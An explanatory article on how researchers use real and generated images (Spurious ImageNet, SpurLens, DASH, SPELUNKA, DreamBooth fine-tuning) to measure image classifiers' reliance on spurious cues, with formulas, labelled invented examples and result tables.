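# Using generated images to measure how far image classifiers rely on spurious cues

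## Spurious cues, and why a fixed test set can miss them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It learns the labels from examples, and the best-known set of examples is ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, including "hummingbird". People often photograph hummingbirds at garden feeders. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found a feeder visible in 15 per cent of the hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15 per cent. They then searched large photo collections and found real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four different ImageNet classifiers all labelled "hummingbird".

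The feeder is a spurious cue (many papers say "spurious feature"), which is something in an image that often accompanies a class without being part of it, and that a classifier uses as evidence for the class. The class object is the thing the label names, here the bird. Ordinary collections of test photographs contain few pictures of one without the other. Image generators can produce such pictures on request, and since 2022 several research groups have used them to measure how heavily classifiers rely on spurious cues.

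### From correlation to harm

Let Cₖ be the set of all images that contain an object of class k, and S the set of all images that contain the cue s. Neuhaus and colleagues call s a correlated feature of class k when Cₖ ∩ S and S ∖ Cₖ are both non-empty, meaning that some images show the cue with the object and some show it without. Taken literally, this condition is very weak, since one image of each kind would satisfy it. Most of what they mean is in their accompanying remark that the cue occurs frequently with the object but does not imply it.

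A correlated cue becomes spurious when a classifier uses it as evidence for k, and harmful when the cue alone, with no class object in the image, is enough to make the classifier predict k. Both properties depend on the classifier, so the same feeder may be harmful for one classifier and make no difference to another. Not every spurious cue is a fault. People use context too, as Neuhaus and colleagues point out, and a brown blur beside a feeder probably is a hummingbird. A cue also need not be an object. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, found ImageNet classes in which several models relied strongly on things outside the object, and named watermarks and background artefacts among the common sources.

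Harm takes two forms. In a spurious class extension, the classifier predicts k on all of Cₖ ∪ S instead of only on Cₖ. For example, it predicts "hummingbird" for images of feeders with no hummingbird. In a spurious shared feature, two classes k and l both have the cue, but more of the training images that show it belong to k. The classifier associates the cue with k and then predicts k for images in S ∩ Cₗ. Neuhaus and colleagues give the example of a water jet, which appears with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats. The classifier therefore labels many fountains with a jet as "fireboat".

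The two forms can occur together. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers also appear with bees, so the classifiers labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. A picture that contains a class's cue but not its object is a cue-only image for that class, whatever else it shows. For example, a picture of a fountain with a water jet is a cue-only image for "fireboat".

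### What a held-out accuracy figure cannot show

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled images collected with the training images but not used for training. Such a set has the same correlations as the training set. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the consequence with a toy problem, in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when they controlled for location.

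A network could classify those training pictures by at least three features: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location. Any of the three can work well on test pictures drawn in the same way, so a high score there doesn't show which one the network learned to use. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same pattern in medicine, where a pneumonia detector worked on X-ray scans from some hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

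Even when a held-out set does contain a few cue-only images, they hardly move the average. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, give the arithmetic for multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, and it applies to classifiers unchanged. Take all the images that lack the class object, and let β be the share of them that show the cue. Let r₁ be the rate at which the model reports the object when the cue is there, and r₀ the rate when it is not. The overall rate of false reports is

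r = (1 − β) · r₀ + β · r₁.

Images without hummingbirds vary widely and very few show a feeder, so β is close to zero. If r₀ is also close to zero, r stays small however large r₁ is. A similar identity holds for accuracy on images that contain the object. If a fraction α of these images lack the cue, overall accuracy is below accuracy on the images with the cue by only α times the accuracy gap between the two groups. The more often the cue accompanies the object, the smaller α is and the less the gap affects overall accuracy.

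Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that monitoring test performance cannot detect a class extension, which is likely to be noticed only after deployment. A shared cue does cause errors on a held-out set, because the set includes fountains with jets, but low accuracy on fountains does not identify the jet as the cause.

A bigger test set may not help, since Geirhos and colleagues argue that systematic biases persist in very large datasets. A second fixed set may also share the shortcuts of the first. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) tested this in text question answering by training new models on datasets that others use as independent tests. Even the models trained on two of the better datasets relied significantly on three and four, respectively, of the seven shortcuts examined. If models can learn a shortcut by training on a test set, a model that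 already uses that shortcut may score higher on the set. A tester therefore needs a set that deliberately breaks up the combinations found in training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robot-control models. Its ordinary tests keep the pairings of visual cue and task that occurred in training, and its harder tests recombine them.

### Generating the missing combinations

Someone who wants a picture of a feeder without a bird can take one, search for one or generate one. Taking photographs gives strong control over the content, but it is slow and expensive, and it may be infeasible for an object such as a polar bear. Searching is cheap, but it works only if the picture exists and the search engine finds it. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) found in *Dataset Interfaces* that for many uncommon combinations of object and setting, searches often failed to return an image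 with both.

Generating images avoids some of these limits. A generator can produce combinations that few people have photographed, and a tester can ask for a change in one factor by editing one phrase of a written description. The testing can also be automated. The system in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) has tools to generate pictures from descriptions such as "a dog standing on the grass" and to obtain a classifier's confidence score for each picture. A generator can also supply unlimited images, which MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, name as its advantage over filtering images from the internet.

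Most of this work uses text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step under the guidance of a text prompt. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, derive the method in full, but the idea is short. In training, the developer takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε.

As the step t increases, aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the image gradually disappears. A neural network receives the noisy image and the step number and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes part of that noise and repeats. MaungMaung and colleagues used 25 such steps. Their generator, Stable Diffusion, runs these steps on a compressed representation of the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. Some generators predict the clean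 image instead of the noise, and the related flow-matching models mix image and noise in different proportions. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) shows that a simple rescaling converts between these descriptions.

The prompt enters at every step. A text encoder turns it into numbers, and the network makes two predictions of the noise, one with the prompt and one without. The generator then combines them:

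prediction used = unprompted + λ · (prompted − unprompted).

Here λ is the guidance scale. At λ = 0 the prompt has no effect, at λ = 1 the generator uses the prompted prediction unchanged, and larger values move the image closer to the prompt. Not all papers define the scale this way. *Accelerating Diffusion via Hybrid Data-Pipeline Parallelism Based on Conditional Guidance Scheduling* (2026) adds the difference to the prompted prediction, so its scale is one lower for the same effect.

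A random number generator produces the starting noise, and the seed is the number that initialises the generator. A sampler is the rule for removing noise, and some samplers add no further randomness. *Towards a Golden Classifier-Free Guidance Path via Foresight Fixed Point Iterations* (2025) describes one of these, DDIM, as deterministic. With such a sampler, the same seed, prompt and settings produce the same picture, and changing the seed produces a new one.

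Generating more images with new seeds is easy, but it does not guarantee variety. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, report that text-to-image models often produce homogeneous output. In *DIMCIM* (2025), one model given a generic prompt for refrigerators varied their colour very little, although it could produce other colours when the prompt named them. Similarly, a thousand images of feeders generated from one prompt may all show the same red plastic feeder, and the result would then be precise only for feeders of that kind. Models can also produce rare variants too often. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, looked through 100 generated pictures of crayfish and found that 9 per cent contained a blue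 one, against an estimated one in 10,000 in nature. They acknowledge that their method can demonstrate failures but cannot prove that there are none.

A more awkward limit is that generators have learned associations of their own. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) observed in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* that images generated from "a duck" almost always include water and those from "a polar bear" include snow, while a butterfly requested in a beehive often appears on a flower. They connect such failures with the order in which an image is generated, where early steps fix the layout and later steps add detail but cannot undo that layout. When the prompt asked for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the first steps had already produced a night scene with a moon. Testers most want combinations that photographs rarely show, and these are therefore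 likely to be among the harder ones to generate.

### Two measurements

One basic measurement is the share of cue-only images that the classifier assigns to the cue's class. MaungMaung and colleagues call this spurious accuracy, a name that is a little misleading because a high value means strong reliance on the cue. For the other basic measurement, the tester keeps the class object in the picture, changes the cue and records how far accuracy falls. The change may remove a helpful cue or add a misleading one.

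Each measure needs a comparison set without the manipulation. For spurious accuracy, these images contain neither the cue nor the object. For the fall in accuracy, they contain the object with its usual cue or, if the tester adds a misleading cue, the object without that cue. Hosseini and colleagues use all four combinations of cue and object, with real photographs. The model Llama-3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96 per cent of the time in street scenes and 83 per cent of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. Among images with no hydrant, it detected one seven times as often in street scenes as in random images.

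The counts in this example are invented. Suppose a tester generates 200 images for each of the four combinations of hummingbird and feeder, present or absent, and counts how many the classifier labels "hummingbird".

| Invented counts | Feeder in the image | No feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird in the image | 190 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| No hummingbird | 120 of 200 | 4 of 200 |

Spurious accuracy is 120 out of 200, or 60 per cent, against 2 per cent when the feeder is missing too, so the feeder adds 58 percentage points. If the bottom right cell held 110 instead of 4, the feeder would add only 5 points, and the tester should suspect that something else in the pictures, perhaps the garden or a trace of the generator, was influencing the classifier. In the top row, accuracy is 95 per cent with the feeder and 80 per cent without it.

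Suppose the same classifier is tested on a held-out set of 1,000 photographs. The set contains 100 hummingbirds, 90 of them at feeders, and 900 other pictures, two of which show a feeder without a hummingbird. At the rates in the table, accuracy on the hummingbirds would be about 93.5 per cent. Getting both pictures of empty feeders wrong would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which would be easy to overlook.

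The two measurements can also give conflicting results. A classifier that labels an image "bird" when it contains either a bird or a feeder will have a high spurious accuracy, but its accuracy on bird images won't drop when the feeder is removed. A classifier that requires both will lose much of its accuracy when the feeder is removed, but it will never label a bare feeder as a bird. A low value on one measurement is therefore no evidence about the other.

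In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. For each suspected cue, they generated ten pictures with it and ten without, keeping the correct answer the same. In their illustration, the answer is "sunny" and the misleading cue is an open umbrella. They kept the 124 cues that lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. With ten pictures in each set, that is a difference of three pictures. A model whose true accuracy was 70 per cent on both sets would show such a gap by luck about one time in nine, so some of the 124 cues may have been kept by chance.

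OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest of the 15 models on the pictures with the cue, at 51 per cent. It scored 82 per cent on questions without a known spurious cue. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the cue, but the second set of questions came from existing benchmarks with their original images, so the two sets also differ in their questions and in whether the pictures were generated. The ten generated pictures without the cue are the better baseline.

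### What makes a test image valid

A generated picture can serve in either measurement only if it meets four conditions:

1. The intended cue is visible in it.
2. The class object is present or absent, as the design requires.
3. The tester knows the correct label.
4. Nothing else differs from the comparison images.

The butterfly generated on a flower instead of in a beehive fails the first. For the second, absence is harder to check than presence, because a feeder picture with a small bird in the background looks much like one without. If the bird is there, a classifier that answers "hummingbird" would be right.

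Labels can be wrong for several reasons. Wiles and colleagues estimate that their generator drew the wrong object 1.45 per cent of the time even for unambiguous prompts. That error rate matters little when the spurious accuracy is 60 per cent, but it could obscure a failure that occurs once in a thousand images. Some prompts are ambiguous ("walking stick" can mean a cane or an insect), and one of their prompts, for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, produced a lemon and no visible saltshaker. Photographs have the same problem. Hosseini and colleagues dropped keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from one analysis because these objects often appear in the dataset without a label, so correct answers would have been counted as errors.

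A confounding shift is an unintended difference that changes along with the one under study. For example, when Vendrow and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for plates in new settings, almost all the plates were empty, whereas ImageNet plates usually hold food. Reusing the seed gives two pictures the same starting noise, but it does not guarantee the fourth condition. Changing the prompt alters the predicted noise from the first step, before the layout is set, so removing the word "feeder" can also move the bird, turn it around or replace the garden behind it.

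## Photographs that show the cue without the object

Real photographs of a cue without its object are the natural standard of comparison for generated ones, because they cannot contain a generator's mistakes. Neuhaus and colleagues collected 7,500 such photographs, 75 for each of 100 ImageNet classes, in a dataset they call Spurious ImageNet. ImageNet has no labels for cues such as feeders or graffiti, so they first had to work out which cues classifiers use and then find photographs of those cues without the objects.

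### Finding cues inside a classifier

They searched the internal features of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers. Their version is adversarially robust, which means that its developers trained it to resist small deliberate pixel changes. Just before its output, the network describes an image x by a list of 2,048 numbers, φ(x). Each class k has a weight for every number, and wₖ is the list of those weights. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives

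ψₖ(x) = wₖ ⊙ φ(x),

which records how much each of the 2,048 features adds to the score for class k. The score itself, before the network converts it into a probability, is the sum of the entries of ψₖ(x) plus a constant bₖ.

One feature often serves several classes, so a single feature is a poor guide to what the network has learned about hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for combinations of features instead, using principal component analysis on each class separately. Let mₖ be the average of ψₖ over the training images of class k. The first component, v₁, is the direction in which those images differ most from mₖ. The second, v₂, is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to v₁, and so on. (In technical terms, these are the eigenvectors of the class's covariance matrix, each scaled to length 1.) The contribution of component l to the class score of an image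 is

αₗ(x) = ⟨1, vₗ⟩ · ⟨ψₖ(x) − mₖ, vₗ⟩.

The second factor measures how far the image lies from the class average along vₗ. The first is the sum of the entries of vₗ, and it converts that distance into units of class score. The contributions add up exactly to the score:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + ⟨1, mₖ⟩ + bₖ.

The last two terms are the same for every image, so any difference between two images in their score for class k comes from the αₗ.

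Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two features instead of 2,048. The class average is (3, 1), the "feeder" direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph has ψₖ = (3.6, 1.8). The photograph differs from the average by (0.6, 0.8), a distance of 1 along the feeder direction. The entries of that direction sum to 1.4, so the feeder component adds 1 × 1.4 = 1.4 to the photograph's score, which accounts for all of the difference between that score and the class average.

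Because the components describe variation within a class, the method works well for a cue that only some of the training images show. A cue present to the same degree in all of them would be captured in mₖ rather than in the components.

To see what a component responds to, the group started from a uniform grey image g and altered its pixels, in 200 steps, to make αₗ as large as possible:

zₗ = g + δ, with δ chosen to maximise αₗ(g + δ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 30.

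The limit keeps the total change small. For the second hummingbird component, a feeder appeared in the grey image but no bird did. The same procedure produces meaningless noise on an ordinary classifier, so they needed a robust one. For each class, they visualised the 128 components with the greatest variance and kept the ten whose visualisations the classifier assigned to that class with the highest probability. A high probability suggests that the cue alone may be enough for the classifier to predict the class.

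A machine-learning researcher then reviewed the ten components of every class, looking at each component's visualisation, the five training images with the largest αₗ, and heat maps of the regions that raised αₗ. The researcher labelled a component spurious only if the visualisation mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps lay mostly off the class object. Each class took about 45 seconds, and all 1,000 took about 13 hours. A second person checked the resulting 337 cues and removed 15, leaving 322 cues in 233 classes.

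That total depends heavily on the criteria. Salient ImageNet, an earlier catalogue that examined single features and had five people vote, lists 630 cues in 357 classes. Yet it has none for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including hummingbird. The 767 classes in which Neuhaus and colleagues found nothing may therefore still have spurious cues, since they checked only ten components of one network for each class and applied a strict test.

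Later work tries to do without the human labeller. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) extract the links between internal concepts from a vision transformer's trained weights and automatically flag suspicious ones. Suppressing the ten most important concepts for a class cut the accuracy of one model, CLIP, from 60 to 22 per cent. The drop shows that the concepts matter to the prediction, but only pictures of the cue without the object can show that the cue is harmful.

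### Collecting the photographs

The photographs came from OpenImages, a public collection of about nine million. Neuhaus and colleagues selected 100 of their cues, one per class, and four classifiers: the robust ResNet-50 and three ordinary ones (a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B). For each cue, they took the images that at least two of the four classifiers assigned to the cue's class and sorted them by αₗ. Two people then went through the images at the top of the list and added to the dataset only those that both agreed showed the cue but not the class object.

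For the examples that illustrate their paper, they used a stricter rule that required all four classifiers to predict the class. Of the 625 top-ranked images for each class, between 77 (hummingbird) and 179 (freight car, whose cue is graffiti) met this rule and did not show the object.

Many of the 77 hummingbird images showed red flowers and no feeder. The component responds to both, and OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders, so Neuhaus and colleagues searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for more. In the dataset, they describe the cue for this class as "bird feeder/red flowers". A classifier's hummingbird score therefore averages over two cues, and the contents of OpenImages largely determined their proportions.

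### The spurious score

The dataset contains only cue-only images, so a tester could simply report spurious accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues chose a measure that also uses ordinary test photographs of the class. Let pₖ(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to class k. For each class they compute

AUCₖ = P( pₖ(x⁺) > pₖ(x⁻) ),

where x⁺ is a randomly drawn test photograph of the object and x⁻ a randomly drawn photograph of the cue alone. AUC stands for "area under the curve", after another way of calculating the same quantity. A value of 1 means that every photograph of the object gets a higher probability than every photograph of the cue, which Neuhaus and colleagues treat as no reliance on the cue. At 0.5 the classifier does no better than chance at telling the two apart. The spurious score is the mean over the 100 classes, so here, unlike with spurious accuracy, a high value is good.

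The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.630 overall but well below chance on some classes. Its score for "flagpole" was 0.279, so a flag without a pole usually received a higher "flagpole" probability than a real flagpole did. ConvNeXt-L, a much more accurate network, scored 0.803 when trained only on the standard ImageNet. It scored 0.910 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned (trained further) on the standard ImageNet. Two other networks also scored higher with the ImageNet-21k training.

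| Spurious score (1 = no reliance) | Standard ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ViT-B (AugReg) | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

A plausible reason is that ImageNet-21k has classes for some of the cues, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A network trained to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds cannot rely on a feeder alone to identify a hummingbird. However, the larger collection also differs in many other ways, and the pattern has exceptions. For example, the Swin-L network scored only 0.820 when trained on ImageNet-21k and rose to 0.898 after fine-tuning.

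Among networks trained only on the standard ImageNet, higher accuracy does not reliably mean a higher score on Spurious ImageNet. A ResNet-101 was more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 (82.8 against 81.2 per cent) but scored much lower on Spurious ImageNet (0.748 against 0.851). This would be expected if ordinary test sets rarely contain the cue without the object.

A high AUC can also be misleading, because it compares probabilities and ignores which label the classifier finally chooses. Measuring how often a classifier is wrong about a bare cue therefore requires the spurious accuracy as well. If a classifier gave every hummingbird a probability of 0.99 and every empty feeder 0.90, its AUC would be a perfect 1 and its spurious accuracy 100 per cent. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-L came close to this with "quill", whose cue is handwriting. Its AUC was 0.93, yet it labelled more than 70 per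 cent of the photographs of handwriting "quill". For "puck" the AUC was 0.69 and the spurious accuracy 100 per cent. The puck in an ice-hockey photograph is tiny or out of sight, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned the object.

### What the dataset can support

Spurious ImageNet contains only photographs that had already misled at least two classifiers. This selection exaggerates how often the cue misleads classifiers, especially those used to select the photographs. Two results suggest that the effect is still real. A second robust ResNet-50, which was not used in the selection, scored 0.651, close to the first one's 0.630. Neuhaus and colleagues also gathered 30 photographs without any automatic filter: ten of feeders, ten of buildings or canals without gondolas, and ten of American flags without poles. The first robust ResNet-50 still predicted the associated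 class for 21 of the 30.

They used the same 30 photographs to check that their components really carry the cues. They subtracted the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class score,

fₖ(x) − Σₗ max(αₗ(x), 0),

and left the rest of the network alone. The wrong predictions fell from 21 to 7. Thirty photographs from three classes are a small sample, but no classifier had chosen them.

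The dataset also lacks a comparison set with neither cue nor object. Hosseini and colleagues added one, made up of random ImageNet photographs, when they tested four multimodal language models on the dataset by asking whether each picture contained the object. GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered yes for 3.2 per cent of the cue-only photographs and 0.3 per cent of the random ones. For LLaVA-v1.6, the most easily misled of the four, the figures were 12.5 and 2.2 per cent. These rates are lower than the classifiers', but the tasks differ. A standard ImageNet classifier must pick one of 1,000 labels, none of which is "bird feeder", whereas a language model can answer no.

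The dataset's small size is a more practical constraint. With 75 photographs per class, a spurious accuracy near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, even if the photographs were a random sample. Adding photographs means going further down the ranking, where the cue is weaker, and having two people check each one. A new cue requires repeating the whole process, and OpenImages may not have enough photographs of a rare one. MaungMaung and colleagues modelled their generated images on this dataset to avoid that limit.

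### Newer searches through existing photographs

Since 2025 several groups have automated most of this work and turned it on models that handle both images and text. Hosseini and colleagues' system, SpurLens, replaces the analysis of internal features with a guess. For each object, GPT-4 lists 32 things that commonly appear with it, and further questions remove unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object or things that are hard to outline in a picture. An object detector called OWLv2, which can look for anything that a user names, then gives every photograph a confidence score for each remaining cue. SpurLens sorts the photographs by that score and puts yes-or-no questions about the object to the model under test, using the K photographs at the top and the K at the bottom (K is 50 or 100). The gap is

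rate of "yes" in the top K − rate of "yes" in the bottom K.

SpurLens computes this separately for photographs with and without the object, and reports the cue with the largest gap in each case. For "bird" and the model LLaVA, that cue was a feeder.

On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0 per cent of the time with the strongest cue and 67.6 per cent without it. When the object was absent, the model still reported it in 1.4 per cent of photographs without the cue and 11.2 per cent with it. People who checked the detector agreed with it about whether the cue was present in roughly nine out of ten photographs.

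Picking the largest of many gaps guarantees a positive result even when no cue has any effect. Hosseini and colleagues measured this bias by sorting the photographs at random 16 times and keeping the largest gap. For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, random sorting gave a gap of 10.6 points, about half of the 20.4 that SpurLens found. For Qwen2-VL on HardImageNet, a set of 15 classes known for strong cues, random sorting gave 5.3 points and SpurLens found 5.9, so there is little sign of a real effect. If more than 16 of GPT-4's suggestions passed the filter for an object, the random figure is too low.

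The photographs at the two ends of a ranking also differ in more than the cue. The strongest cue for "truck" was a hitch, with a gap of 43 points for Qwen2-VL. A photograph in which the detector can find a hitch probably shows the truck large and close, which alone would make the truck easier to recognise.

Relying on GPT-4 to propose cues also misses any that it would not generate. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) avoids this limit by using a generated picture only as a search query. The method adjusts the picture until a multimodal model reports an object that OWLv2 does not detect in it, then searches ReLAION-5B, a collection of web images, for similar real photographs. Together with a simpler text-based search, this found about 950,000 photographs, in more than 19,000 groups, in which one of three models reported an absent object. Some associations were hard to anticipate; for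 example, LLaVA-NeXT reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs. When people checked ten photographs for each of 380 objects, 5.2 per cent of the photographs did contain the object and another 7.8 per cent were ambiguous.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, study models such as CLIP, which score how well a picture matches a text and can therefore rank photographs for a search. Their system has one model write a caption for every photograph and another extract the things mentioned. For each thing e it then computes

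Δ(e) = share of the k top-ranked photographs that mention e − share of all photographs that mention e.

A model called AIMv2 favoured smiling faces by 12 percentage points for the query "person" on a set of face photographs. When Parent and colleagues repeated the test on a second set of faces, 14 of 15 associations had the same direction.

They also prove that a flawed captioner can still give Δ the right sign. If the captioner mentions e with probability p₁ when it is in the picture and p₀ when it is not, the expected value of the measured Δ is (p₁ − p₀) times the true one, so its sign is right as long as p₁ exceeds p₀. They assume, however, that both probabilities are the same among the top-ranked photographs as in the whole set. If a model ranks sharp, well-lit faces first and the captioner detects smiles more reliably in those photographs, the captioner could cause an apparent excess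 of smiles.

SPELUNKA's main result, an average AUC of 0.93, measures how well 16 of the extracted terms predict which photographs CLIP will rank in the top 5 per cent. The AUC in Spurious ImageNet measures something different. A term can predict the ranking without being spurious, since "ring" is a good reason to rank a picture highly for "jewelry". Because SPELUNKA usually compares photographs that all show the queried object, it can show a preference for a cue but not whether the cue alone would be enough.

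All three systems depend on what people have already photographed. SpurLens needs at least K photographs with the cue and K without it. It still produces a ranking when the collection contains hardly any examples of the cue, so a small gap may reflect a shortage of pictures rather than a robust model. Augustin and colleagues report that even ReLAION-5B sometimes has too few images similar to a misleading one to show that the error is systematic. SPELUNKA ignores anything mentioned fewer than ten times.

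In one experiment, Parent and colleagues made the missing pictures by converting a random half of a set of television photographs to greyscale. They then had CLIP rank the whole set for the word "expensive". None of the top 20 was grey, which would happen by chance less than once in a million trials. Because they had picked the greyscale half at random, the size of the television or the room around it could not explain the result.

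## Generated images that show the cue without the object

MaungMaung and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on a few photographs from Spurious ImageNet to generate more like them, instead of searching for more photographs. They did this for six ImageNet classes: hummingbird, freight car, fireboat, gondola, flagpole and koala. They wanted images that would mislead several classifiers, having noticed that some of the photographs mislead one but not another.

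To prompt for a cue, such as "a red flower", a tester must be able to describe what misleads the classifier, which may be more specific than the cue's name. When MaungMaung and colleagues changed only the colour of a red flower that a classifier had labelled "hummingbird", the label changed too. Fine-tuning the image generator on example photographs can convey such details without a description.

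### Teaching the generator a new word

The basic technique is DreamBooth (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), which puts a particular object into new scenes. A user supplies three to five photographs of, say, one dog and captions each of them "a [V] dog", where [V] is an identifier, a short string that means almost nothing to the generator before fine-tuning. An ordinary word such as "special" would keep its old meaning, and the software may split a random string such as "xxy5syt00" into single letters that have strong associations of their own. Ruiz and colleagues therefore picked rare entries from the text encoder's vocabulary. After fine-tuning on these captioned photographs, the generator can draw the same dog from a prompt such as "a [V] dog on the beach".

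The noun matters as well, because it connects the new word with what the generator has already learned about dogs. Ruiz and colleagues measured how closely generated pictures resembled the real subject, using a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical images. The score was 0.74 with the correct noun, 0.45 with a wrong one and 0.30 with none.

Fine-tuning on so few images has two side effects. One is language drift, in which the generator loses the ability to draw other dogs and draws this one even when the prompt is just "a dog". The other is reduced variety, in which new pictures repeat the poses and viewpoints of the originals. To counter both, Ruiz and colleagues added a prior-preservation loss. Before fine-tuning, the unmodified generator makes pictures from the prompt without the identifier, and these "prior images" serve as additional training examples. The extra loss reduced the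 similarity between supposedly random dogs and the particular dog from 0.66 to 0.49. Their measure of variety rose only from 0.37 to 0.39, so the loss seems to reduce language drift more than it reduces repetition.

MaungMaung and colleagues used the technique for a cue instead of an individual object. For "hummingbird", the prompt is "a photo of a [V] flower". The reference photographs show different scenes, so the generator has to connect [V] with whatever the photographs share. That should include the cue, but it could also include a close-up view or a blurred green background. The word "flower" may narrow the cue too, since the prompt will presumably produce few of the feeders that also appear in the hummingbird photographs.

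### The training objective

The full objective has three terms, and training makes their weighted sum as small as possible:

L = L_ref + λ · L_prior + κ · L_sim, where

L_ref = E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, y)‖²

L_prior = E ‖ε′ − ε̂(z′ₜ, t, y′)‖²

L_sim = cos( ψₖ(x), ψₖ(x′) ).

Here x is a reference photograph and x′ is a prior image. Their compressed versions, with noise ε and ε′ mixed in at step t, are zₜ and z′ₜ. Of the prompts y and y′, only y contains the identifier. ε̂ is the noise the network predicts, and E is an average over images, steps and random noise. L_ref trains the generator to produce the reference photographs from the new word, and L_prior trains it to keep producing ordinary flowers from the old word. The weights λ and κ were both 1 in the main experiment.

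Stable Diffusion's developers kept its text encoder frozen, so in standard DreamBooth only the noise-predicting network changes. MaungMaung and colleagues trained the text encoder along with that network, which lets the numbers that represent [V] and every other word change too. This was not new, although they present it as a difference from DreamBooth. Ruiz and colleagues mention the possibility for Stable Diffusion, and Hugging Face's *DreamBooth* guide, which documents the library that MaungMaung and colleagues used, lists it as a standard option that "yields much better results". The guide's example also uses the same learning rate, number of steps, batch size and prior-preservation weight as their experiment.

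The new term is L_sim, the spurious feature similarity loss. It uses ψₖ, the class-weighted features of the robust ResNet-50 that Neuhaus and colleagues had used to search for cues. The cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Because training minimises the sum, a positive κ should make the features of ordinary flowers less like those of the references. This fits the stated aim of separating spurious from non-spurious images, though it does not directly make the [V] pictures more like the references.

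As printed, however, the term cannot affect training. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight of the generator according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. x is a photograph, and x′ is a picture the generator made before fine-tuning began. Neither changes when the weights do, so the gradient of L_sim is zero.

The software presumably did something else. One possibility is to estimate the clean compressed image from the predicted noise,

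ẑ = (z′ₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ,

decode it into pixels and use the result in place of x′. The gradient could then pass back through the classifier and the decoder to the noise predictor and the text encoder. The paper describes neither this route nor any other. It links to no code for the method, and there appears to be no public repository, so how the term influenced the generator remains unclear.

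Even with a working gradient, L_sim would be an imprecise measure of the cue because it uses ψₖ unchanged, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted the class average from ψₖ before looking for cues. In the previous section's invented example, the class average was (3, 1) and the feeder photograph had ψₖ = (3.6, 1.8). The cosine between the two is 0.99, although they differ along exactly the direction that represents the feeder.

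### Results for 75 images per class

For each class, MaungMaung and colleagues chose six photographs from Spurious ImageNet that had misled all four of their classifiers. The classifiers were two standard ResNet-50 networks with different published weights (V1 and V2), the robust ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The researchers fine-tuned the generator on the six photographs for 800 steps, generated 75 images without discarding any, and ran the four classifiers on them. For comparison, they also ran the classifiers on all 75 Spurious ImageNet photographs for the class, including the six used for fine-tuning.

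| Spurious accuracy, per cent | Hummingbird: photographs | Hummingbird: generated | Gondola: photographs | Gondola: generated | Koala: photographs | Koala: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 V1 | 60.00 | 90.67 | 49.33 | 100.00 | 48.00 | 52.00 |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 37.33 | 60.00 | 73.33 | 100.00 | 50.67 | 56.00 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 93.33 | 100.00 | 98.67 | 100.00 | 48.00 | 66.67 |
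| ViT-B/16 | 33.33 | 98.00 | 50.67 | 100.00 | 38.67 | 78.67 |

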